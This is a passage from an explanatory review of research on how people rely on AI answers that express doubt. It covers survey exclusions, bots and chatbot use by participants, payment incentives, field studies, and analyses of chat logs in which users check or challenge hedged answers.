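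Leaving careless responses in would have hidden much of the hedge's effect. If all 252 excluded responses were random clicks, spread evenly across the groups, they would have matched the AI half the time whether or not it hedged. Including them would have shrunk the effect of first-person hedges on agreement from 6.1 points to about 3.8.

Some of the behaviour that researchers exclude as inattention may resemble ordinary use. Accepting an AI's answers without reading the questions properly is a form of overreliance, but a participant who does this will struggle to recall the questions later and so will look inattentive. The participants who remain are probably more careful than real users, and more likely to notice a hedge.

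Exclusions can also make the groups less comparable. If hedges make people read more carefully, fewer people in the hedge groups will fail the memory check, and the groups will no longer contain the same mix of people. The final groups in the medical experiment ranged from 92 to 114 people, a spread that chance could easily produce, but groups of similar size can still contain different kinds of people. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking attention before participants see any AI replies, or at least show how much it matters by repeating the analysis with everyone included.

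Entry requirements also affect who takes part. Even without the Masters qualification, workers in the medical experiment needed 2,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rating, which excluded anyone new to MTurk. Kim and colleagues adopted strict rules because the data from their less restrictive pilot studies were too poor to use. The resulting participants were very experienced and may be quicker than most people to suspect that a researcher has planted errors.

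### When participants use AI themselves

Participants can also get another AI to do the task. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) linked workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on a research platform and found that only 1% had help from ChatGPT, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Most of the workers (68%) had used it for a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

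The histories are stronger evidence than a survey, in which people may not admit to using AI. But they came from weekly ChatGPT users who agreed to share them, so the 1% may be too high for workers who seldom use ChatGPT and too low for those who had something to hide or used a different chatbot.

Using language models to answer survey questions appears to be much more common on some platforms than others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted text. They suspected but could not confirm that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on MTurk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI use in up to 45% of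 submissions to one laboratory's studies, a figure that Xu and Malkin treat as an upper limit.

Experiments on hedging mostly ask yes-or-no questions, which give participants less reason to use a chatbot than having to write a paragraph would. But participants may still use one, since half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved choosing from a limited set of responses.

A participant who asks another chatbot gets an answer that doesn't depend on the hedge in the experiment. A hedge's six-point effect would hardly change if 1% of participants did this for every question, but it would shrink to about 1.2 points if 80% did. Kim and colleagues let participants use any resource they liked, so some people in the no-AI group may have consulted a chatbot, which could distort the baseline.

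Software can also complete a whole survey on its own. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. Attention checks are weak protection against a capable AI, but the result doesn't show that many people use one.

A study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific suggests that few survey respondents are bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon's team found that under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The suspect responses were much poorer than those of the AI chatbots the team tested, so they probably came from older, simpler bots. Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers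 test its detector, as Westwood points out. Guntuku's low figure is also reassuring, although it measures people getting help from AI, not software working alone.

Dishonest participants may be a bigger problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) describes people who join surveys from other countries and understand little English. They are especially unsuited to research on hedging because they may not notice the difference between "it is" and "it seems like". Researchers have no single reliable way to remove such people, as *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found for polling.

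Some researchers deliberately replace participants with AI. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. A simulated sample with the same fault could hide how much individuals vary in, for example, how often they open links.

### Do professionals respond differently?

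The right response to a hedge depends partly on what a person already knows. Suppose an AI's hedged answers to yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time. A novice who can only guess should accept them, but a specialist who is right 80% of the time should usually reject a hedged answer that conflicts with their own. If the specialist and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI will be right in only about 27% of their disagreements. A specialist who ignored the hedge and accepted the AI's answer would therefore make more mistakes, while a novice would be sensible to do the same. Researchers therefore can't judge a hedge for specialists by testing it on novices.

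Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnostic recommendations online, with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both moderate and high levels gave participants a more accurate idea of how the AI worked and improved their cognitive load (the mental effort the task required). The high level did not make the AI seem more transparent. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount best supports appropriate reliance.

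The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Jaki and colleagues linked the displays to appropriate reliance through a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step such as better understanding. They randomly assigned the displays but could not randomly assign understanding, so people who understood the AI better may also have been better at diagnosis.

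The experiment also can't show whether professionals respond differently from the public, because it had no lay group. Researchers would need to give both groups the same cases and hedges. Even then, a difference could come from knowledge, experience with similar software or professional habits, so they would also need to measure how well each person did without the AI.

Professional samples tend to be small because specialists are harder to recruit. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Jaki and colleagues had about 34 in each group, if the groups were equal, which would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Fogliato and colleagues had only 19 radiologists in total.

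Hiring professionals doesn't make the stakes realistic either. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis in an online experiment doesn't harm a patient or risk a complaint.

### What does each kind of payment reward?

Researchers often use money to make a decision matter to participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers. Bonuses appeared in 52 of the papers, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Most researchers did not explain how they had chosen the amounts. Only five papers discussed how participants learned about the payment scheme, although a bonus can't influence people who don't understand it. The search ended in November 2023, so newer studies may do better.

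A flat fee rewards people for finishing. Participants in the medical experiment earned $5 whether their answers were right or wrong. That was $15 an hour at the expected 20 minutes, but someone who finished in ten minutes earned $30. The quickest way to get through the questions would have been to accept every AI answer and ignore every hedge.

Many people work harder than a flat fee requires. In the same experiment, the no-AI group reported searching the web for nearly all their answers, even though they earned nothing extra for accuracy. They may have been curious, conscientious or worried that Kim and colleagues would reject careless work and lower their approval rating, although the researchers approved and paid everyone who finished. An experiment with flat pay can therefore still be informative, but researchers have to guess what motivated the participants.

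Points, like those in the *REL-A.I.* trivia game, give people a goal and make clear which choices count as good, but they don't change what people earn. Participants who didn't care about the score lost nothing by clicking at random, and those who enjoyed the game might have taken risks they would avoid with money or health at stake.

Paying a bonus for each right answer rewards accuracy, but the bonus is often too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a one-minute web search raises a person's chance of being right from 65% to 75%. With a bonus of ten cents per right answer, the search earns an average of one cent, or 60 cents an hour. A participant who cares only about money would do better to skip the search and move on to another paid task.

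Bonus rules can also have unintended effects. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that paid a $5 bonus to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. If the AI is right on 70% of the questions, a participant can earn the full bonus by always agreeing with it, and earns nothing more by catching its mistakes.

In another study, participants gained five cents for a right prediction and lost two for a wrong one. If declining to rely on the AI costs nothing, relying on it pays on average when its answer has more than a 29% chance of being right (2 ÷ 7). Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine should want much better odds, so participants who relied on the AI sensibly in the study would look reckless by that standard.

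In a third study, participants earned $1 if their final answer on one randomly chosen prediction was right. Any question could count, so they had a reason to take every one seriously. This scheme also removes the incentive to give two different answers, an incentive that may have affected Bo and colleagues' experiment.

### Do higher stakes change reliance?

Two experiments that varied the bonus produced different results. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked MTurk workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. After each of 40 predictions, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either a flat $1.50 or $1.50 plus ten cents for each correct final prediction.

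In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked Prolific participants to identify which of four exits was the real one in large mazes, with an AI suggesting an answer. A correct answer earned one cent for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half.

| | Speed dating | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,994 | 114 |
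| Bonus per right answer | None or $0.10 | $0.01 or $0.50 |
| Bonuses each person saw | One | Both |
| Outcome measured | Agreement, switch fraction and reported trust | Acceptance of wrong AI answers |
| Effect of the larger bonus | None detected | Less overreliance |

The speed-dating result is fairly strong evidence that ten cents made little difference to overall reliance. With about 1,000 people at each level of pay, the experiment could probably have detected a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues paid a flat fee in their later experiments. They warn that higher stakes might still matter, for example when doctors make life-or-death decisions.

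In the maze experiment, the estimated difference in accepting wrong answers between the two bonus levels was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. If this figure is in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the one-cent bonus. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, partly because each person saw only about two wrong answers at each bonus level.

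The total amount of money probably doesn't explain the different results. Participants could earn up to $4 in bonuses in the speed-dating experiment and about the same in the maze experiment. But the maze bonus depended on only about eight decisions, so each one was worth five times as much as a decision in the speed-dating experiment.

A more likely explanation is that extra effort was more useful in the mazes. A participant could find out whether the AI was right by tracing the path. Nobody can tell for certain from a profile whether one stranger will want to see another again, so trying harder was not a good way to earn the bonus. If so, a bonus should reduce overreliance on AI for medical questions when people can look up the answers, and do much less when they can't.

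The speed-dating experiment may also have missed an effect of the bonus because the researchers counted agreement with right and wrong predictions together. The model was right 80% of the time. If the bonus lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by eight percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by two, people would have become more accurate, but overall agreement would not have changed (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0).

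Participants saw both the one-cent and 50-cent bonuses, which may have made the larger one more noticeable. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed both because people judge gains and losses against a reference point, and 50 cents looks generous next to one cent. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to try harder for the larger amount. A fairer comparison of the two tasks would randomly assign each person to one level of pay and report results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

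The maze experiment also suggests that making answers easier to check can reduce overreliance more than raising the bonus does. Half of the participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, so they could notice when it crossed a wall. This reduced overreliance by 2.47, on the same scale as the bonus effect of 0.93. Researchers who offer a large bonus but make checking difficult may still find a lot of overreliance.

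### Can a bonus make people too careful?

Paying participants for right answers can make an experiment less realistic. People often ask chatbots about things that hardly matter to them, and accept the answer without checking because a mistake would do no harm. A participant who can earn 50 cents for each right answer has a reason to check the answers to even trivial questions. The bonus may also make participants suspect that some of the AI's answers are wrong. The results could therefore make ordinary users seem more careful than they are.

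The size of the bonus can also determine whether a hedge appears to work. Suppose a participant doesn't know any of the answers and can either accept the AI's answer or check it. Checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort the participant values at ten cents. The participant believes that unhedged answers are right 90% of the time and hedged ones 60%. Checking helps the participant earn the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so its average benefit is the bonus multiplied by the chance of an error.

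| Bonus per right answer | Benefit of checking an unhedged answer | Benefit of checking a hedged answer | Answers worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.04 | None |
| $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.20 | Hedged only |
| $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.80 | All |

The hedge changes the participant's behaviour only when the bonus is between 25 cents and $1. At ten cents, no check is worth the effort, so the participant ignores the hedge. The participant checks everything when the bonus is $2, whether or not the answer is hedged. Experiments with the same hedge and the same kind of participant could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the bonus.

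Real participants have motives besides money, so these thresholds would not apply exactly. But the example shows why researchers can't conclude that a hedge is useless just because it had no effect at one level of pay. The first-person hedges in the medical experiment raised accuracy even though participants earned a flat fee, which suggests that many of them cared about being right for reasons other than pay.

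Money is also a poor substitute for some real stakes. Kaur and colleagues cite prospect theory, in which people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so missing a 50-cent bonus may feel less serious than losing 50 cents of one's own. Neither resembles the prospect of harming a patient. Researchers could give participants money at the start and deduct some for each mistake, but Kaur and colleagues note that penalties raise ethical questions, especially for people who depend on this work for income.

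Researchers would do better to test the same hedge at several levels of pay and record when people check the AI's answer. If the hedge prompts checking at every level, it will probably help many kinds of user. If it prompts checking only at 50 cents, researchers need to find out how much ordinary users care about their questions before recommending it.

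## What do people do when a deployed assistant expresses doubt?

People who use an assistant in daily life ask their own questions, and nobody pays them for right answers. Some let researchers read their conversations, which show what users wrote after the assistant hedged. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from such conversations in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*.

### Accepting, checking and challenging

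Each exchange is an assistant's answer and the user's next message. They come from 98,007 English-language conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to make available.

A language model read each exchange and gave the user's message one of four labels:

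- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- Checking: the user asks for evidence or confirmation.
- Challenging: the user disputes the answer or offers a correction.
- Not qualifying: the answer made no checkable claim, or the user did not respond to it.

If an assistant gives Friday as a deadline, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking the answer, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging it. A message that does both counts as challenging. About three-quarters of the exchanges (368,644) qualified for analysis, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these.

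Biswas and Lin found hedges by searching the answers for a fixed list of phrases that express doubt. They compared how users replied to answers with and without these phrases, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and the point in the conversation.

The results are relative risk ratios. The ratio for checking is the number of users who checked per user who accepted when answers were hedged, divided by the same figure for unhedged answers. A ratio of 1 means that hedging made no difference to the balance between checking and accepting.

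The ratio for checking was 1.10 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.14), and the ratio for challenging was 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07). These differences are small. Suppose users accept 70 of every 100 unhedged answers, check 12 and challenge 18. At these ratios, they would accept about 69 of every 100 hedged answers, check 13 and challenge 18.

Hedges were associated slightly more strongly with checking than with challenging, a statistically significant difference. But the difference did not appear in ShareChat, where both ratios were 1.07, and the WildChat estimate was too imprecise to confirm it. This is weak evidence that hedges in general lead users to ask for support instead of arguing.

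The results also varied with the topic of the user's first message. The table shows the ratios, then the percentage-point difference between hedged and unhedged answers.

| Topic | Checking (ratio) | Challenging (ratio) | Checking (points) | Challenging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
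| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Self-expression | 1.07 | 1.02 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Other or unknown | 1.10 | 1.12 | +0.8 | +1.5 |

In technical help, the ratio of checking to challenging was 1.26 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones (1.08 ÷ 0.86, before rounding), mostly because users challenged hedged answers less often. The rise in checking was smaller and just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Overall, users questioned hedged technical answers about 1.5 percentage points less often than unhedged ones. This may be because a tentative diagnosis of a computer problem gives users less to contradict than a confident one.

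Biswas and Lin also tested how well they could predict a user's reply, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the answer, including hedges, scored 0.551. Those based on the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.592. Combining all the measures raised the score to only 0.621, so they leave out most of what determines a reply.

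Differences between users may be part of the missing explanation. In conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned at least 71% of answers. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before. That link disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation, which suggests that some people question answers often throughout a conversation, or that some tasks lead them to.

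### Why the hedge may not be the cause

The assistants did not hedge at random. Suppose users ignore hedges and question 40% of answers to hard questions and 20% of answers to easy ones. If the assistant hedges on 60 of 100 hard questions and 30 of 100 easy ones, users will question 33% of hedged answers and 27% of unhedged ones, a six-point gap that comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

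In ShareChat, ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hedged in 46.7% of their answers, compared with 37.1% for other ChatGPT models. Users also questioned the reasoning models more often (37.6% against 32.5%). People may choose reasoning models for harder questions, which could raise both figures. The main analysis adjusts for the model and the topic but has no measure of question difficulty.

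A conversation also doesn't show what the user does elsewhere. Someone who reads a hedge, searches the web and then continues the task without questioning the answer counts as accepting the answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has the same limitation. In 9,830 conversations with Claude, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced output such as a document or code. Anthropic notes that these users may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague instead.

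The analysis leaves out users who don't reply, which can distort the ratios. In another invented example, users accept 700 of 1,000 unhedged answers and check 120. With a hedge, 70 of those who would have accepted leave to search the web and never come back. That leaves 630 acceptances and 120 checks, for a relative risk ratio of 1.11, even though no more users asked the assistant for evidence. The ratio would fall if the people who left were those who would have asked for a source.

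Most conversations probably end with an answer that gets no reply, so the analysis could be missing tens of thousands of final answers from the 98,007 conversations. These answers may be especially important because they may often be the ones users acted on.

Biswas and Lin also did not know which answers were correct, so they could not tell whether users were right to accept or challenge a hedged answer. Fact-checkers could assess at least a sample of the answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 responses. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Users did not always notice the errors, and in two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes.

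Checking whole conversations would take much more work. *WildClaims* (2025) found 121,905 factual claims in 7,587 messages from WildChat, or about 16 per message. Many appeared in tasks such as editing or creative writing, where the user had not asked for facts. One label per reply can't show whether a user doubted one of 16 claims or all of them.

The conversations may not be typical either. People may share a conversation because the answer was impressive or absurdly wrong. WildChat users agreed to let others see what they wrote, so they may have avoided private questions about health or money, where a hedge could matter most.

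### How accurate are the labels?

One person reviewed 650 exchanges without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels, and 92% of both the challenging and the not-qualifying labels. These percentages measure how often the labels the model assigned were right, but not how many checks or challenges it missed. No second person reviewed the same exchanges to test whether people agree on the categories.

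The labeling errors are large compared with the effects. Accepting labels make up 71.3% of qualifying replies, so if 19% of them are wrong, about 14 of every 100 replies are mislabeled, while the difference associated with a hedge is about one check per 100. If the model made the same errors after hedged and unhedged answers, they would mostly make the difference harder to detect. But the model read the assistant's answer as well as the user's reply, so the hedge could have affected the label.

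The search for hedges was also imprecise. In a sample of about 20 flagged answers, the reviewer agreed that 72% expressed doubt, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. Searching for a list of phrases can easily flag wording such as "this may be served cold", which doesn't express doubt.

### A field study of gig drivers

Experiments in everyday settings can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who sees which expression of uncertainty. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 51 people who drove or delivered for services such as Uber and DoorDash. Participants used a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated their earnings.

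This was an earlier, simpler kind of AI tool than a chatbot. It averaged what drivers in the same city had earned at each hour in August 2023, then picked the best-paying hours that fitted the driver's availability. The uncertainty was about how much a driver would earn, whereas a chatbot's hedge is usually about whether a statement is true.

Chen and colleagues assigned roughly equal numbers of drivers to four versions. The table shows trust and reliance during the trial, adjusted for other differences such as whether drivers thought the estimates had been accurate.

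| Version | Estimate shown | Trust (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Average for the week | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily | Average for each day | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | Low, average and high earnings | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with hedge | Same range, more cautious wording | 2.77 | 0.59 |

All versions also gave hourly estimates. The cautious wording changed the prediction from what "you will earn" to what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

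The researchers conclude that hedging made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. They base this on a comparison between the hedged version and the basic one (p = 0.04), but the hedged version also showed a range, which the basic one did not. Compared with another version that showed a range and differed only in wording, the hedged version significantly lowered trust (p = 0.02) but did not significantly change reliance (p = 0.49). With about 13 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

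The 51 drivers had two weeks in which to use the tool for seven days, and 33 completed all seven. On working days, they received a schedule before their first available hour and a survey after their last one. They were free to ignore the schedule.

The reliance score was based on drivers' survey responses, not on a log of when they drove. A driver scored 1 for a day if they said they would use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. They scored 0 if they planned to use it less, planned to pause or missed the survey. A driver could therefore have ignored every recommendation and still scored 1 every day by completing the surveys and saying they would keep using the tool as much. Drivers earned $2 for each daily survey and another $20 for finishing the trial, so some may have continued for the money.

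Interviews with seven of the drivers suggest that behaviour could differ greatly even when scores were similar. Two planned their day around the schedules, two treated them as a reference and three mostly did not use them. One driver who had the hedged version still lost trust, partly because the low end of the range seemed implausibly low.

Drivers found out each day what they had earned, so the trial could relate their reliance to outcomes, which a single session without feedback can't do. Their reliance score was 0.21 higher when they felt that their earnings had matched or beaten the estimate (p = 0.003). Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so a hedge may have a different effect on them over time.

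### Warnings in everyday chats

A more recent field study added warnings to real conversations with chatbots. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude install a browser extension. A second AI model read each reply and flagged problems such as overconfidence or possibly made-up facts. The extension hid these flags during the first week and showed them during the second.

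Users questioned the chatbot, for example by asking for a source or correcting it, after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones. This increase of 2.1 percentage points (24% in relative terms) was not significant. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. Combining the two would have obscured most of this shift, although the researchers treat these finer categories as descriptive because their labels were less reliable.

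Users' reports of their own behaviour varied with the question. At the end of the second week, 32 of the 45 said that the extension had led them to ask more follow-up questions, and 19 said that it had led them to verify information elsewhere. But when they rated how often they did such things, all five ratings were lower than in the first week, one of them significantly. In a later survey, 26 said that when they used chatbots without the extension, they now verified more than they had before the study.

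These answers may be compatible. Some users described the extension as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Warnings can therefore make people more careful with flagged answers but less careful with unflagged ones. Frequent hedges could similarly make users less careful with unhedged answers.

The study is weak evidence about the effects of warnings. The flags were hidden in the first week and visible in the second for everyone, so the change could also reflect different questions in the second week. Elangovan and colleagues could have avoided this by hiding a random half of the flags in both weeks. Participants could also earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, which gave them an unusual reason to pay attention. Finally, the warnings came from another AI, and users may react differently when an assistant expresses doubt about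 its own answer.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university, 116 of whom used both the university's own chatbot and ChatGPT. ChatGPT always displayed a warning that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot had a warning only on the login page. People who used both reported more trust in the university's chatbot and noticed fewer made-up facts in its answers. The lack of a constant warning may have made them less watchful, but the university's logo or a real difference in accuracy could also explain the result.

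### No public randomised test in a live assistant

As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to have randomly given users of a live AI assistant hedged or unhedged answers and measured whether they relied on the answers. Developers may have run such tests privately.

The closest large experiment took place in a research setting. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 participants to different versions of a search tool, and 817 of them saw coloured highlighting that marked uncertain statements. Random assignment makes this good evidence of the highlighting's effects, but participants knew that they were in a study and that some of the information might be fictitious.

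Developers do run randomised tests of other features on live products. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test that randomly assigned code editor users to different versions of an AI that suggests code. The researchers also checked that each version received its intended share of users, since an imbalance can reveal a fault in the assignment.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared chatbot models on a million prompts each. With one new model, the share of replies that users marked with a "Love" reaction rose 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more reactions per 100,000 replies. A live test of hedging could detect equally small changes, so a shortage of users is unlikely to be what stops a large developer from running one.

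Finding a good outcome to measure would be harder. A reaction shows whether a user liked the answer, but people may dislike a hedge that helps them avoid a mistake. Accepting a suggestion in a code editor is at least a form of reliance, but a chat window usually has no equivalent action. Developers could record link clicks and follow-up questions, then ask a random sample of users what they did with the answer.

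### Diaries, interviews and surveys

Researchers can learn about checks that happen outside the chat by asking people directly. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients kept a four-week diary of how they used chatbots for health questions. They made 587 entries and then took part in interviews. A diary like this can connect a chatbot's answer to a later visit to the doctor, which a chat record can't do unless the patient mentions the visit.

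Researchers can also use diaries to track people across assistants. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) asked people who used several AI models to log each use for four days, including which model they chose and why. If someone asks a second model to check the first model's answer, a record from the first could look as though the person had simply accepted it.

However, keeping a diary can change behaviour. Someone who has to write down how they used an answer may think harder about whether to trust it. The patients earned $1.50 for each valid entry, which may also have encouraged them to consult a chatbot more often than usual.

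Interviews depend less on memory when participants bring their records. For *Relying on LLMs* (2026), 16 students brought recent chat logs to sessions of about 90 minutes. An interviewer can point to a hedge in a log and ask what the student did next. But the student may still be guessing, and students choose which logs to bring.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a browser extension to track visits to other sources during an experiment on information search, so it didn't have to rely on participants' memory of what they checked. Most people who opened the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension. Those who remained may have been less concerned about privacy than most users, and some may have avoided tracking by using a separate window.

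Surveys reach more people, but their questions are usually about AI in general. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. Biswas and Lin labelled 71% of qualifying replies as accepting, but that is a share of messages rather than people, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't show that either measure is accurate.

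The study that cites the KPMG figure also surveyed 192 people about made-up facts in ChatGPT's answers. Of those who used such tools, 49% said these errors had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. One participant explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Others seem to have lost trust during the survey, after it showed them an example of an error, so their answers, though honest, describe an attitude that the survey had just changed.

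Few of these studies examine hedges specifically. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) asked 52 people to rate how much disclaimers influenced them in a simulated setting, but did not measure whether they had read the disclaimers. It recommends recording reading time and checking behaviour in more realistic settings.

### Why the numbers are not comparable

The 10% higher ratio for checking in chat records is hard to compare with the 6-point fall in agreement that Kim and colleagues found for first-person hedges. The table shows how much the two results differ.

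| | Chat records | Medical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers observed | The user's next message | The answer the participant submitted |
| Who is included | Users who replied and engaged with the answer | Participants who passed the quality checks |
| Which answers had hedges | Those where the assistant happened to hedge | A random half |
| Were the right answers known? | No | Yes |
| Result | Ratio of checking to accepting 10% higher | Agreement 6.1 percentage points lower |

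The laboratory effect and the 10% from the chat records are on different scales. In the laboratory, agreement fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, which is a drop of 6.1 percentage points, a relative drop of 7.5%, or a drop of about 30% in the odds of agreeing. The laboratory effect can therefore look smaller or much larger than the 10%, depending on the scale.

The two results measure different behaviour, so converting both to percentage points would not make them comparable. A user who asks "Are you sure?" and then adopts the answer counts as checking in the chat records but would count as agreeing in the experiment. A user who looks the answer up elsewhere, finds it is wrong and continues the task without mentioning the error counts as accepting in the records but would count as disagreeing in the experiment.

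Suppose a hedge leads six of every 100 users to reject an answer they would otherwise have adopted. If all six look up the answer elsewhere and continue the task without mentioning the error, their replies will still count as acceptance, and the chat records will show no effect. The small difference in the records is therefore not evidence that hedges matter less in ordinary use.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of evidence more easily if they measured the same behaviour in both. In an experiment with a live assistant, they could label each participant's reply to a hedged answer as accepting, checking or challenging it, and also record the participant's final answer. This would show how often people who seem to accept a hedged answer in the chat later reject it.
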